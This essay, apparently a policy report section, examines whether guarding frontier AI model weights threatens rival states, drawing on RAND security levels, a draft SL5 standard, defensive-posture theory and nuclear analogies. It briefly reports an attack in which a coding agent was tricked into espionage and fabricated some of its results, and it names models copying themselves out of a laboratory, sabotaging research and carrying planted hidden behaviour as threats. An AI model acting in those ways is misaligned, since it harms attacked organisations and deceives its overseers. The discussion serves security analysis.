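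It also does not cover quieter harm. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller writes that there is certainly some threshold below which limited or ambiguous attacks carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Espionage and small acts of sabotage fall below it, and they are what the tested models would help with most. Premise 2 therefore holds in a restricted form against a nuclear-armed rival. The model endangers the rival's secrets, its civilian networks and perhaps its position in a limited war, but probably not its survival.

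### What a rival believes

A rival's leaders may not accept that conclusion. Mueller argues that stability depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what decision-makers believe and expect. If Chinese leaders believed that an American model would soon neutralise their nuclear forces, Fearon's reasons for thinking this impossible would calm them only if they found those reasons persuasive. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential, while admitting that the US government has little influence on how the subject is discussed compared with companies that want to attract investors.

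By December 2026 even governments were not playing down AI's capabilities. According to The Rupture Brief, the American notice on cryptography referred to "SI companies", where SI stands for super intelligence. British officials responded to the range test with the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). China's top intelligence official has also publicly expressed concern about frontier AI. These public statements can serve other purposes, such as winning budgets or embarrassing an opponent, so they are weaker evidence of fear than changes in behaviour that required sacrifices would be.

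A rival's beliefs can also make it less alarmed than the test results justify. Mueller suggests that China's leaders may be content to let the Americans make a breakthrough first and then copy it, or may doubt that the US government can control a system built by a private laboratory. The quarrel over Anthropic gives them some grounds for that doubt.

An assessor needs to keep the test results separate from evidence of a rival's alarm. If alarm alone were enough to establish premise 2, any government could get a neighbour's model classed as threatening by complaining about it. But an assessor who counted only the tests would miss the reactions that make a security dilemma dangerous.

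### Questions to ask about any model

Most of these questions have factual answers, although some of the facts are secret:

- What has the model done without human help, with its safeguards off, against systems that nobody weakened for the test? Were defenders active, and when did the test take place?
- How much of the same work could the rival do with models it already owns or can download?
- Which rival is in question, and which of its systems are exposed? How long would it need to repair them?
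- What flaws has the owner already found with the model, whom has it told, and which has it kept to itself?
- Who can order the model's use against another state, and could the company that built it refuse? Does the evidence consist of published orders and contracts, or of unnamed sources?
- Does the rival have a secure second-strike force, or an ally with one? If so, which of its interests could the model still harm?
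- What do the rival's leaders believe the model can do, and have they spent money or moved forces because of it?

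## Sort the protective measures by what they deny a rival

Once an assessor knows what a model could do to a rival, they can examine how the model is protected. "Securing the weights" can mean a lock on a server cabinet, a background check on an engineer, a ban on publishing research or a second data centre in another city. An assessor can sort these measures by what they prevent a rival from doing: copying the model, seeing what it can do, or disabling it.

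Protective measures can keep a rival from copying a model (theft protection), stopping it (sabotage protection) or learning about it. The third category is separate because a rival that can neither steal nor damage a model may still learn a good deal about it by using a public version, reading papers, hiring former staff or spying. What the rival learns may alarm or reassure it, and if it learns nothing, it has to guess.

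### Levels defined by the attacker

Most discussion of laboratory security uses a five-point scale that comes from RAND (2024), an American research institute. For its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the authors interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could manage each. They then defined each security level (SL) by the attackers a system at that level should withstand:

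| Level | Attackers | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate, opportunistic efforts | – |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations | 4 |
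| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The same agency can appear at both SL4 and SL5, depending on how much it wants the model. A leading agency can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones, in which a dedicated team tailors its research to one target.

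RAND's security levels describe the odds of stopping an attacker, and the wording is more cautious at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. A system that is likely to stop one attempt may still be unlikely to stop every one of several. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, a rival that makes ten will succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time. One success is enough, because the owner cannot get a copied file back.

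The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

RAND also limited its scale to theft. The scale doesn't cover a model's integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with it, or its availability, meaning that it runs when its owner needs it. A laboratory could therefore score perfectly and still be easy to shut down. At SL5, the protections against theft reduce availability, because engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a serious fault.

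### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turned the top level into requirements and widened its purpose. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. Its goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

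They consider an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation and use access that a state has built up over decades. They mainly consider a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research. By that stage, they expect a model's value to come more from research inside the company than from paying customers. They think other states will have strong incentives to acquire such a model or to prevent their rivals from having one.

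The draft covers four kinds of asset: models above a capability threshold that each laboratory sets, research and software that would help someone build a comparable model, model inputs, and model outputs. It covers inputs because an attacker could use corrupted data to plant hidden behaviour, and outputs because a rival could train an imitation on them.

Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all these assets. Protecting confidentiality keeps a rival from copying the model or seeing what it can do, while protecting integrity and availability keeps the rival from stopping the model. A laboratory that met this standard would prevent all three, whereas one that met RAND's original SL5 benchmark would mainly prevent copying. An assessor who hears that a company is "going to SL5" should ask which document the company is using.

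The building rules are another clue to what an operator fears. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues apply one set of construction requirements to operators who mainly worry about theft of weights and encryption keys, and a different set to those who also worry about sabotage, theft of research, or AI systems acting on their own. The last worry is not about foreign states but about a model that might try to copy itself out of the laboratory or sabotage research there. They say that defences against this overlap substantially with defences against spies. A rival government also has its own reasons to want such a model contained.

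### Laboratory security in late 2026

No frontier laboratory is known to have reached SL4. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with security reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the story and includes Anthropic's objection that RAND had assessed the companies without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, gave the same rating on the record.

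Anthropic's own words are better evidence than an outside rating. In an August risk report, the company acknowledged that it had not built its safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using chains of unknown flaws. According to the report, every other frontier developer falls short in the same way.

In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI that September with the help of an Anthropic model. Using a model or entering a company's systems is well short of copying the weights, but an intelligence service has far more people and money than either group.

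According to the think tank IFP, companies spend too little on security because they bear only a fraction of the harm that a theft or hidden sabotage would cause, and because a company that spends heavily when its competitors do not falls behind them. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the organisers of the SL5 task force say that, on the present path, AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

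### What each measure takes from a rival

The table below rates the main kinds of measure by their purpose. A particular programme may do better or worse.

| Measure | Stops copying? | Hides what the model can do? | Stops sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can reach the weights | Yes | Hardly | Partly |
| Secure hardware for the weights | Yes | No | Partly |
| Isolated networks | Yes | Yes | Remote attacks only |
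| Staff vetting | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Limits on outputs | Imitation only | Partly | No |
| Secrecy about research | Methods only | Yes | Hardly |
| Screening of incoming data and parts | Hardly | No | Corruption only |
| Physical protection | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Duplicate data centres | No, and may help a thief | No | Yes |

Limits on access work because most people who use a model never need to read its weights. A laboratory can give most of its staff an interface for querying the model and let only a few people access the weights directly. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting that group to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. But everyone with the interface still knows what the model can do and might talk about it.

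Secure hardware keeps the weights encrypted except inside the chip that does the calculations, and lets the chip run only approved code. An intruder who controls the surrounding computer gets no usable weights and finds it harder to tamper with the model. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts and officials to rank the field's needs, and two kinds of secure hardware placed in the top ten. Thiergart and colleagues find that the chips now on sale fall short of what SL5 requires.

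The size of the weights also helps the defender, because a laboratory can limit how fast data leaves the building. If a model takes up two terabytes and the outgoing link carries 100 kilobytes a second, copying the whole file would take about 230 days, while ordinary answers are short enough to pass through easily. The limit would not protect short secrets, such as the withheld cryptographic findings.

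### Isolation also hides progress

Isolating a network denies a rival more than any other measure in the table. Thiergart and colleagues would cut the whole research network off from the outside world and keep the weights in separate enclaves within it. A thief would then have no outside connection through which to steal the weights. The isolation would also block remote saboteurs and, whether or not the designers intend it, a foreign intelligence service that only wants to know how far the laboratory has got.

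Rivals already see little of the most advanced work. They can buy access to a public model and test it, but not an unreleased one. They know that unreleased models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography only because the companies and governments said so. Isolation would cut off many of their other sources of information, such as intercepted messages and compromised laptops.

Switching to isolation is itself a signal, however. If laboratories intend to adopt SL5 only when they are close to automating research, a rival that sees one isolate itself may conclude that it has reached that point. The rival would then know that something important was happening but have few ways to find out what, which could influence whether it considers sabotage or attack.

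RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an isolated data center that uses one-way data links and fixed software to protect a model's secrecy and integrity. Because the design limits connections so tightly, the paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. The best-hidden models may therefore be the ones that governments use for the work a rival fears most.

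### People, outputs and research

Staff vetting is marked "partly" in every column of the table because a recruited employee could steal a file, describe it or corrupt it. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting and would require two people to be present for the most sensitive work. They are unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough against a powerful state, and think the government may have to become involved. Government involvement would make the laboratory safer, but it would also make it harder for a foreign observer to tell the company from the state.

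Limits on outputs are meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers and gains some of its abilities without access to its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. A laboratory can respond by showing less of a model's reasoning, watching for suspicious patterns of questions or refusing some customers. Refusing customers also denies a rival its easiest lawful way to learn what the model can do.

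Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some secrets can pass to a rival in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people hold a complete idea. At the top two of their five security levels, a laboratory might also need isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. This secrecy hides both how to build a model and how good the model is, since researchers usually publish the two together. A laboratory that wanted to reassure a rival about its model's capabilities while keeping its methods secret would have to separate the two kinds of information.

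### Buildings and spare copies

Guards, locks and walls protect against both thieves and saboteurs. Screening checks incoming training data for planted content and hardware for hidden changes, so it mainly protects a model from corruption. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect planted content made by a sophisticated attacker.

A duplicate data centre is the clearest case of sabotage protection, because it lets a model keep running after an attacker disables the first site. It also gives a thief a second site from which to steal the weights. RAND lists less secure copies among the ways attackers can reach weights, and recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely watched systems. The SL5 Standard requires each enclave to sit in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues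 admit that these requirements might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

A company has reason to keep its model weights in a few places if it mainly fears theft, and in many if it mainly fears sabotage. An assessor can learn something from a programme's layout that its official description leaves out.

The measure that Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked as most important is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which does not fit in the table. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to laboratories, but this recommendation is for governments. Deterrence can work by threatening to punish the attacker, and a programme that relies on such threats is not purely defensive.

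### The cost of extreme security

Nearly all these measures slow the laboratory's own work. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that some of the classic methods would take away the advantage they are meant to protect. His example is requiring a security clearance for everyone involved in a frontier American company, which would remove the many non-citizens these companies depend on. Research also needs conversation, and dividing up knowledge leaves fewer people looking at each problem. He estimated that no leading company was then more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that slowed research by half was out of the question.

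Brundage would protect the weights of the most capable models very heavily but would not try to protect most research secrets. Weights are easier to protect because they are enormous files that hardly anyone needs to handle, while a person can pass on an idea in a sentence or two. Ideas are also worthless without computing hardware.

Under his programme, a rival would lose its chance of a copy but could still follow much of the laboratory's progress through published work, gossip and people changing jobs. In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues would close those channels too. They assume a laboratory where models do most of the research, which somewhat weakens Brundage's objection, because fewer people would have to talk to each other and isolating them would be less of a burden. No company has tried this yet, so the lighter burden is a guess.

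The objection must also account for these drawbacks, because a measure that delays the owner as long as it delays the thief does not change the owner's lead.

### Criminals and states

Securing a model against criminals and terrorists denies little to a strong rival state. By definition, such a state can probably still break into a system at SL3, so it keeps the option of stealing the model. The rival even benefits, because a terrorist group with a stolen model could use it against the rival as easily as against anyone else. A government that objected to SL3 would in effect be asking for model weights to be left open to theft by criminals.

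At SL4 the rival can no longer rely on a routine operation to get the model and has to use one of its few top-priority efforts. At SL5 it probably can't rely on that either, which leaves it without a fairly dependable way to get a copy without the owner's consent. How much this sets the rival back depends on how quickly it can build its own model. The measures needed at the top of the scale, such as complete isolation and strict secrecy, are also the ones that hide the model and protect it from remote sabotage. Most of what protection denies a powerful rival therefore comes from the last two levels, which the laboratories have not yet reached.

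Some advocates of those steps say openly that they want to preserve a lead. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, urged the American government to help protect unreleased models so that the country keeps its technological edge over China. It also gave an ordinary defensive reason for the same protection, warning that stolen models could help Chinese hackers attack American infrastructure.

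The threshold is different for weaker rivals. A state with few skilled hackers may lose its access at SL3, or may never have had any. AI is also making weaker attackers stronger, and Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* predicts that this will continue. If criminals can use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, laboratories will need SL4 or SL5 measures just to keep criminals out. An owner could then truthfully say it was guarding against criminals, while the same measures also shut out every foreign intelligence service.

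## Test the posture against the standard

Non-offensive defence relied on four features of armies: their range was limited, they depended on their home ground, planners could remove the parts needed for attack, and neighbours could see how they were set up. A guarded model lacks most of these features, though it keeps traces of some.

### Range and home ground

Like a fort, the computers that run a model stay in place, but the model can act on any machine they can reach over a network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the first publicly reported large-scale cyber attack that was largely autonomous. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into trying to spy on about thirty organisations, and left an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to it. The agent looked for weaknesses, collected passwords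 and sorted stolen data. It got into only a few of its targets, and it invented some of its results, so the operators had to check them. The attackers used the model through a commercial service, without a copy of the weights.

The main limit on a model's range is the target's own precautions. A model cannot directly reach a computer with no outside connection, and Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August 2026 that AI did not yet create a way into systems with sound basic security. The Zero Energy test in December weakened that claim. A rival can still shorten a model's reach by isolating and repairing its own systems, but it has to do that work itself and keep doing it, whereas a fort stays in place without anyone's effort.

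The "spider and web" planners tied their mobile forces to depots at home, so that those forces would run out of fuel if they invaded another country. A frontier model also depends on a supply base. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the open Chinese model Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips to run, and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. But unlike an army, which must leave its depots behind to attack, a model can attack from the data centre that supplies it. Jervis made a similar point about guerrillas, who are a defensive force insofar as they need help from civilians, who are likely to give it only against an invader. If states could easily export guerrilla warfare, he wrote, it would serve for attack as readily as for defence.

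Defenders can give the model their own source code and network plans, which an attacker has to discover, so the same model may help defence more than offence. This would make the model less threatening, but its owner would still gain some power to attack.

### Taking out the offensive part

Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could fire on a pursuer but not start a fight. Jervis says this approach cannot be applied to more common weapons. The "missing link" design was a similar attempt for armies, which involved removing river-crossing equipment or another component that an invasion needs.

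The equivalent for a model would be to keep its ability to find and repair flaws but remove its ability to exploit them. That is hard because both tasks need a working demonstration of the flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offence, since tools that detect vulnerabilities can also help attackers. A company can train its model to refuse to attack, but the company can also undo that training.

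The equipment around a model is easier to separate than the model itself. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) lists the costs of converting a civilian model to military use, including research, military hardware, testing, and integration with existing defence systems. A state that had done none of this could not use its model to direct missiles, however capable the model was. Hickey still expects conversion to cost much less than it did for earlier, narrower AI systems, because a general model needs little change to move from customer support to intelligence analysis, or from medical diagnosis to battlefield triage.

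Cyber attacks need even less extra equipment. According to analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the group that misused Anthropic's agent built its own framework to coordinate the work, but its tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. A state that has given up a program for coordinating AI agents can write another one, whereas an army that has given up its bridging equipment has to manufacture more before it can invade, and a rival may notice the manufacturing.

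### What a rival can see

Jervis expected rivals to get warning of an attack because a state must first build and deploy offensive weapons, which almost always takes time and is hard to hide. But the owner of a model can switch it from repairing networks to attacking them by changing its instructions.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain why this matters for agreements between rivals. They note that nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some and not others. They attribute part of the difference to two properties.

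The first property is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they are developed or deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. If the versions are hard to tell apart, each side needs more information to be sure that the other isn't cheating. The second property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It tends to be high when a technology is cheap to adopt and has many uses. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is risky for the state that admits the inspectors, because they may learn about many things outside the agreement.

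An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties as follows:

| | Military and civilian versions look different | Military and civilian versions look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles) | Modest prospects, usually with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) |
| Many uses | Modest prospects, with limited inspections or none (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons) |

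They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, since anyone watching a shipyard could tell a battleship from a merchant ship by its guns and armour. Nuclear technology is harder to judge from outside, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. States still accepted inspections, partly because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

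Anti-satellite weapons had neither advantage. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might pose an unacceptable risk of disclosing information about American space systems. Almost every technology in the dead zone has gone without an agreement.

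AI closely fits the description of that zone. A military copy of a model can be identical to a civilian one and run in the same building. In a later chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that converting a civilian system to military use could take hours instead of months. To find out what a model is for, inspectors would need to see its inner workings and how its owner uses it, which could expose trade secrets and weaknesses in many other systems. Hickey thinks computing power offers the most promising way to tell civilian from military work. Even then, an observer may see the size of a data centre without knowing whether it is modelling the climate or a military campaign.

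Weight protection makes inspection even harder, because the strictest security programmes deny nearly everyone, including most of the laboratory's own staff, the access that an inspector would need. As a possible way round this, Gekker and colleagues suggest that the secure hardware holding the weights could also provide evidence that the owner is keeping its commitments about where a model runs and who can use it. A rival would still have to trust the hardware.

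The framework has two limits as evidence for the objection. First, it is about whether a technology is military or civilian, whereas premise 3 is about whether it is threatening. A military model that only protected an army's payroll would fall in the dead zone without threatening anyone. Second, Vaynman and Volpe think states can choose to make military and civilian versions of a technology easier to tell apart. The United States and the Soviet Union once deployed military missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but later put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground. Separate networks and hardware for military AI might have a similar effect, and Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies to require such differences. No such arrangement exists yet, so for now a rival can learn little about a model's purpose by looking.

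### A worked example

A model that fails all these tests could still be harmless if it added little to its owner's power to attack. Suppose states A and B each have 10 points of defence and 6 of offence. This gives them mutual defensive superiority, Møller's condition for stability. A then trains a model that adds 3 points to its defence and 5 to its offence. The last column of the table gives B's margin of safety, B's defence minus A's offence.

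| Situation | A's defence and offence | B's defence and offence | B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 | 4 |
| A alone has the model | 13 and 11 | 10 and 6 | −1 |
| B copies it | 13 and 11 | 13 and 11 | 2 |
| A alone has a more defensive model | 15 and 9 | 10 and 6 | 1 |
| B copies the more defensive model | 15 and 9 | 15 and 9 | 6 |

When only A has the model, its offence of 11 exceeds B's defence of 10, so B is no longer safe. If B steals a copy, both sides have 13 for defence and 11 for offence, and both are safe again. Protecting the model from theft adds nothing to either side's offence or defence, but it keeps B's margin of defence over A's offence at −1, when a copy would have raised it to 2. Even with the copy, both sides are less safe than they were before A trained the model.

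The more defensive model adds 5 points to A's defence and 3 to its offence. This raises A's offence to 9, which B can still withstand without a copy of the model. By Møller's condition, protecting the model is therefore harmless.

Premise 3 is stricter because it forbids any addition to the threat. B's margin is 1 with the protection and would be 6 without it. For either model, protection lowers B's margin by exactly the number of points that a copy would have added to its defence. By that measure, theft protection fails premise 3 whenever the model would have helped the rival defend itself, which is true of nearly any model worth stealing for military reasons. Møller's condition is more useful to an assessor because it separates protection that leaves a rival exposed from protection that only leaves it less safe than it might have been.

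In general, A's model leaves B safe without a copy if

o < D(B) − O(A)

where o is what the model adds to A's offence, D(B) is B's defence, and O(A) is A's offence before it had the model. In the example, the limit is 4.

If the model adds d to its holder's defence, a copy makes B safe again as long as o is less than D(B) − O(A) + d, which is 7 for the first model. Protection therefore matters most when the model adds at least 4 points to offence but fewer than 7. A model that added 8 would give A an offence of 14. If B copied it, each side would have an offence of 14 against a defence of 13, and either could overrun the other. Theft would then let B strike back but leave both states insecure, so the objection to preventing theft is weaker.

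Protecting the model from sabotage has a similar effect, because it stops B from disabling the model. If B could disable it, A's offence would drop from 11 to 6 and B would be safe again.

These scores are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, reports that critics consider such ratios of attack to defence impossible to measure and prefer concrete ones, such as the number of attackers lost for each defender. An assessor might estimate how many of a rival's important networks the model could enter, and how many of those it could no longer enter once the rival had used its own model to repair them.

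Governments argued over a similar margin at the London naval conference of 1930. Japan wanted 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States would accept only 60. The Japanese spokesman said the lower ratio would make an American attack possible. Jervis notes that American naval officers agreed it would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters, so the two sides disagreed more about policy than about the calculations.

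### If terrorists get the copy

Theft looks like a remedy in the example only because the thief is a state that already had a balance with A. Suppose a copy also reaches a terrorist group with 1 point of offence, and hospitals in A, B and several other countries have 4 points of defence. The model raises the group's offence to 6. The hospitals gain nothing unless someone uses a copy to protect them, and the group has no territory or hospitals of its own to lose.

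Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares what different users gain when a developer releases a model's weights to everyone. The gain to each user depends on whether it would soon have had something equivalent anyway. If substitutes arrive at a constant average rate λ per year, and the model is worth q to a user, the release adds an expected

q × e^(−λt)

at a date t years later. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries such as states. They have a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year, so at that date the release gives them only 39 per cent of the model's full value. Low-resource attackers have almost no other source and gain nearly all of it. Commey chose these rates to show how the model works, so they are not measurements, but they explain why a leak could do more for the weakest attackers than for the strongest.

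If B stole the model, it would have its own reasons to keep the copy from spreading, since terrorists could use it against B too. But A would then depend on B's security as well as its own. Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and distribute the result widely. Some groups could not get the hardware that a large model needs, though others might rent it or break into someone else's. Fearon, who doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence, is more worried that it will help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

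B can get safer without a copy. If A uses its model to find flaws in software that B also relies on, and tells B how to repair them, B's defence might rise by the same 3 points a copy would have added, to 13 against A's 11, while the weights stay secure. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this in December 2026, when they warned the world about weak encryption and kept their methods secret.

### A lock creates no capability

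A defender of weight protection can point out that encryption and guards hurt nobody. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that most measures that protect a country's AI from attack provide little offensive power to make a rival insecure, compared with the tools of conventional warfare. The worked example is consistent with this, because protection adds no points to A's offence.

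This reply seriously weakens the claim that guarding a model is as provocative as building a weapon. Making that claim requires evidence that rivals react to the guarding as they would to a weapon, since that reaction can't be inferred from what the guards can do. The weaker claim, that protection is not wholly defensive, still holds because theft protection limits what B can do in response. Jervis observes that criminals as well as police officers can use bulletproof vests. Police have reason to care whether an armed robber is wearing a vest, even though the vest itself is not a weapon.

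Mueller is also thinking mainly of sabotage and military attack, where the owner is protecting its AI from damage. He does not consider what a rival loses when it cannot copy a model. He admits that a state cannot both make itself as hard to attack as possible and reassure rivals by staying vulnerable.

Part of this reply's appeal is moral, since A paid for the model and B has no right to steal it. That is a good reason to blame B for a theft, but it does not show that B is safe. The objection is about whether B has grounds for fear, and people can reasonably fear things that others are fully entitled to own.

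### The threat comes from the model

Another reply is that the problem lies with the model rather than its protection. If A had never trained the model, A's security measures would protect nothing that B feared, and if A never uses the model against B, no harm follows. On this view, protecting the model is an innocent addition to someone else's earlier decision to train it.

The point about training is partly right. In the example, the 5 points of offence come from the model, and protection only affects how long B has to face them without a model of its own. Theft protection can prolong the imbalance by at most a month if B is a month away from building a model, but the imbalance may last as long as the protection does if B cannot build one at all. Protection therefore measurably raises the threat when the rival is far behind and has few other ways to catch up, but barely raises it when the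 two are close.

The point about use is weaker because premise 3 does not depend on intentions. Even if A intends never to attack, its next government may not share that intention.

An official can still learn from the reply that restraint does more good when applied to the model than to its security. If A limits what it trains or how it uses the resulting model, its offence falls. If A leaves the weights easy to steal, its offence stays at 11, and the most it can hope for is that B steals a copy before anyone worse does. So even someone who fully accepts the objection has little reason to ask for weaker security.

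### Only whole postures count

The strongest objection to the argument comes from Møller, who judged whole postures rather than single weapons. Premise 3 also sets a standard for postures, but the conclusion applies it to one measure, protecting the weights. A strictly defensive army might own some tanks, and by the same reasoning a strictly defensive state might own a powerful model and guard it well.

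If A, after training the first model, scraps older forces worth 2 points of offence without losing any defence, its offence falls from 11 to 9. That is below B's defence of 10, so mutual defensive superiority returns with every lock still in place. Under Møller's condition, protecting a powerful model can therefore be part of a purely defensive posture, unless the rest of the owner's posture leaves the rival exposed.

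This test is harder to pass in practice than on paper, because reducing one kind of offensive capability does not offset another. A state that scraps its tanks does not reassure a rival that fears an attack on its power grid. The state has to limit its capacity for the kind of harm the model makes possible, for instance by disbanding the units that would use the model to break into foreign networks.

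The rival also has to believe in the restraint. Blagden gives two reasons why some theorists think it never will. An aggressor may adopt a harmless-looking posture to deceive, and a state can switch many capabilities from defence to attack when its aims change. Both reasons apply unusually strongly to a model, because it looks the same whatever its owner wants and can be converted to attack so quickly.

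Blagden still thinks the balance between attack and defence matters, because a state that wants to attack is less likely to do so if it expects to fail. By that argument, real restraint by A would make war less likely even if B never believed in it, because A would have less to attack with.

States might want stronger assurances than that. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two kinds. The first would promise that AI development will not significantly alter the balance of power among major states. The second would allow the balance to shift but promise that one state's AI will not threaten another's sovereignty, above all by undermining its nuclear deterrent. This second kind resembles Møller's condition, since it lets A grow stronger and keep its model to itself provided that B can still protect what matters most to it.

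A rival will also look at how much offensive power the owner already has. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British Prime Minister, that Hitler was arming for defensive reasons. According to the British record that Jervis quotes, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it could want more arms. Jervis warns that such inferences can be wrong, because states underestimate how much they menace others. But a country with the world's strongest armed forces can expect rivals to ask the same question when it calls a new capability defensive.

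The United States would struggle to answer it. Its armed forces can fight on every continent, and Hegseth's AI strategy calls for them to adopt new commercial models quickly. A small country that had no long-range forces or units for hacking other countries, and used a model to protect its ministries and hospitals, would have a much better claim to a defensive posture. That claim could be sound even if both countries had the same model and guarded it the same way.

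## Compare the protection of nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented example of a heavily protected asset that frightens its owner's rivals. During the Cold War, American strategists argued about which kinds of protection made war less likely. Many favored protecting missiles, even though these could kill millions of people, and opposed protecting the population.

### Silos and submarines

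A bomber parked on an open runway is powerful but easy to destroy. If two rival governments rely on such bombers, either may launch at the first sign of an attack to avoid losing its force, and the other, knowing this, may attack even sooner. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players' fear of each other's fear could multiply a small initial chance of attack.

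Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that to deter an attack, a country must be able to strike back after suffering one, and that even a large force may not be able to. Missiles in hardened silos can survive an attack, as can submarines that an enemy cannot find. A country with such forces can wait to learn whether an alarm is false. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. Forces that can survive an attack also give a rival little to gain by striking first, because retaliation will follow anyway.

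The number of missiles matters too. In *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a book first published in 1960, he supposed that a country needs about 100 missiles left after an attack to deter it, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the attacker fires k missiles at each of N silos, about N × (1/2)^k of the defender's missiles survive. To bring the defender down to 100, the attacker needs:

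| Defender's missiles | Shots at each silo | Attacker's missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 |
| 800 | 3 | 2,400 |

If both sides have 200 missiles, either can bring the other down to the danger line. If both have 800, an attacker that fires all of its missiles still leaves the other side with 400. A treaty that cut both forces from 800 to 200 would therefore make a surprise attack more tempting.

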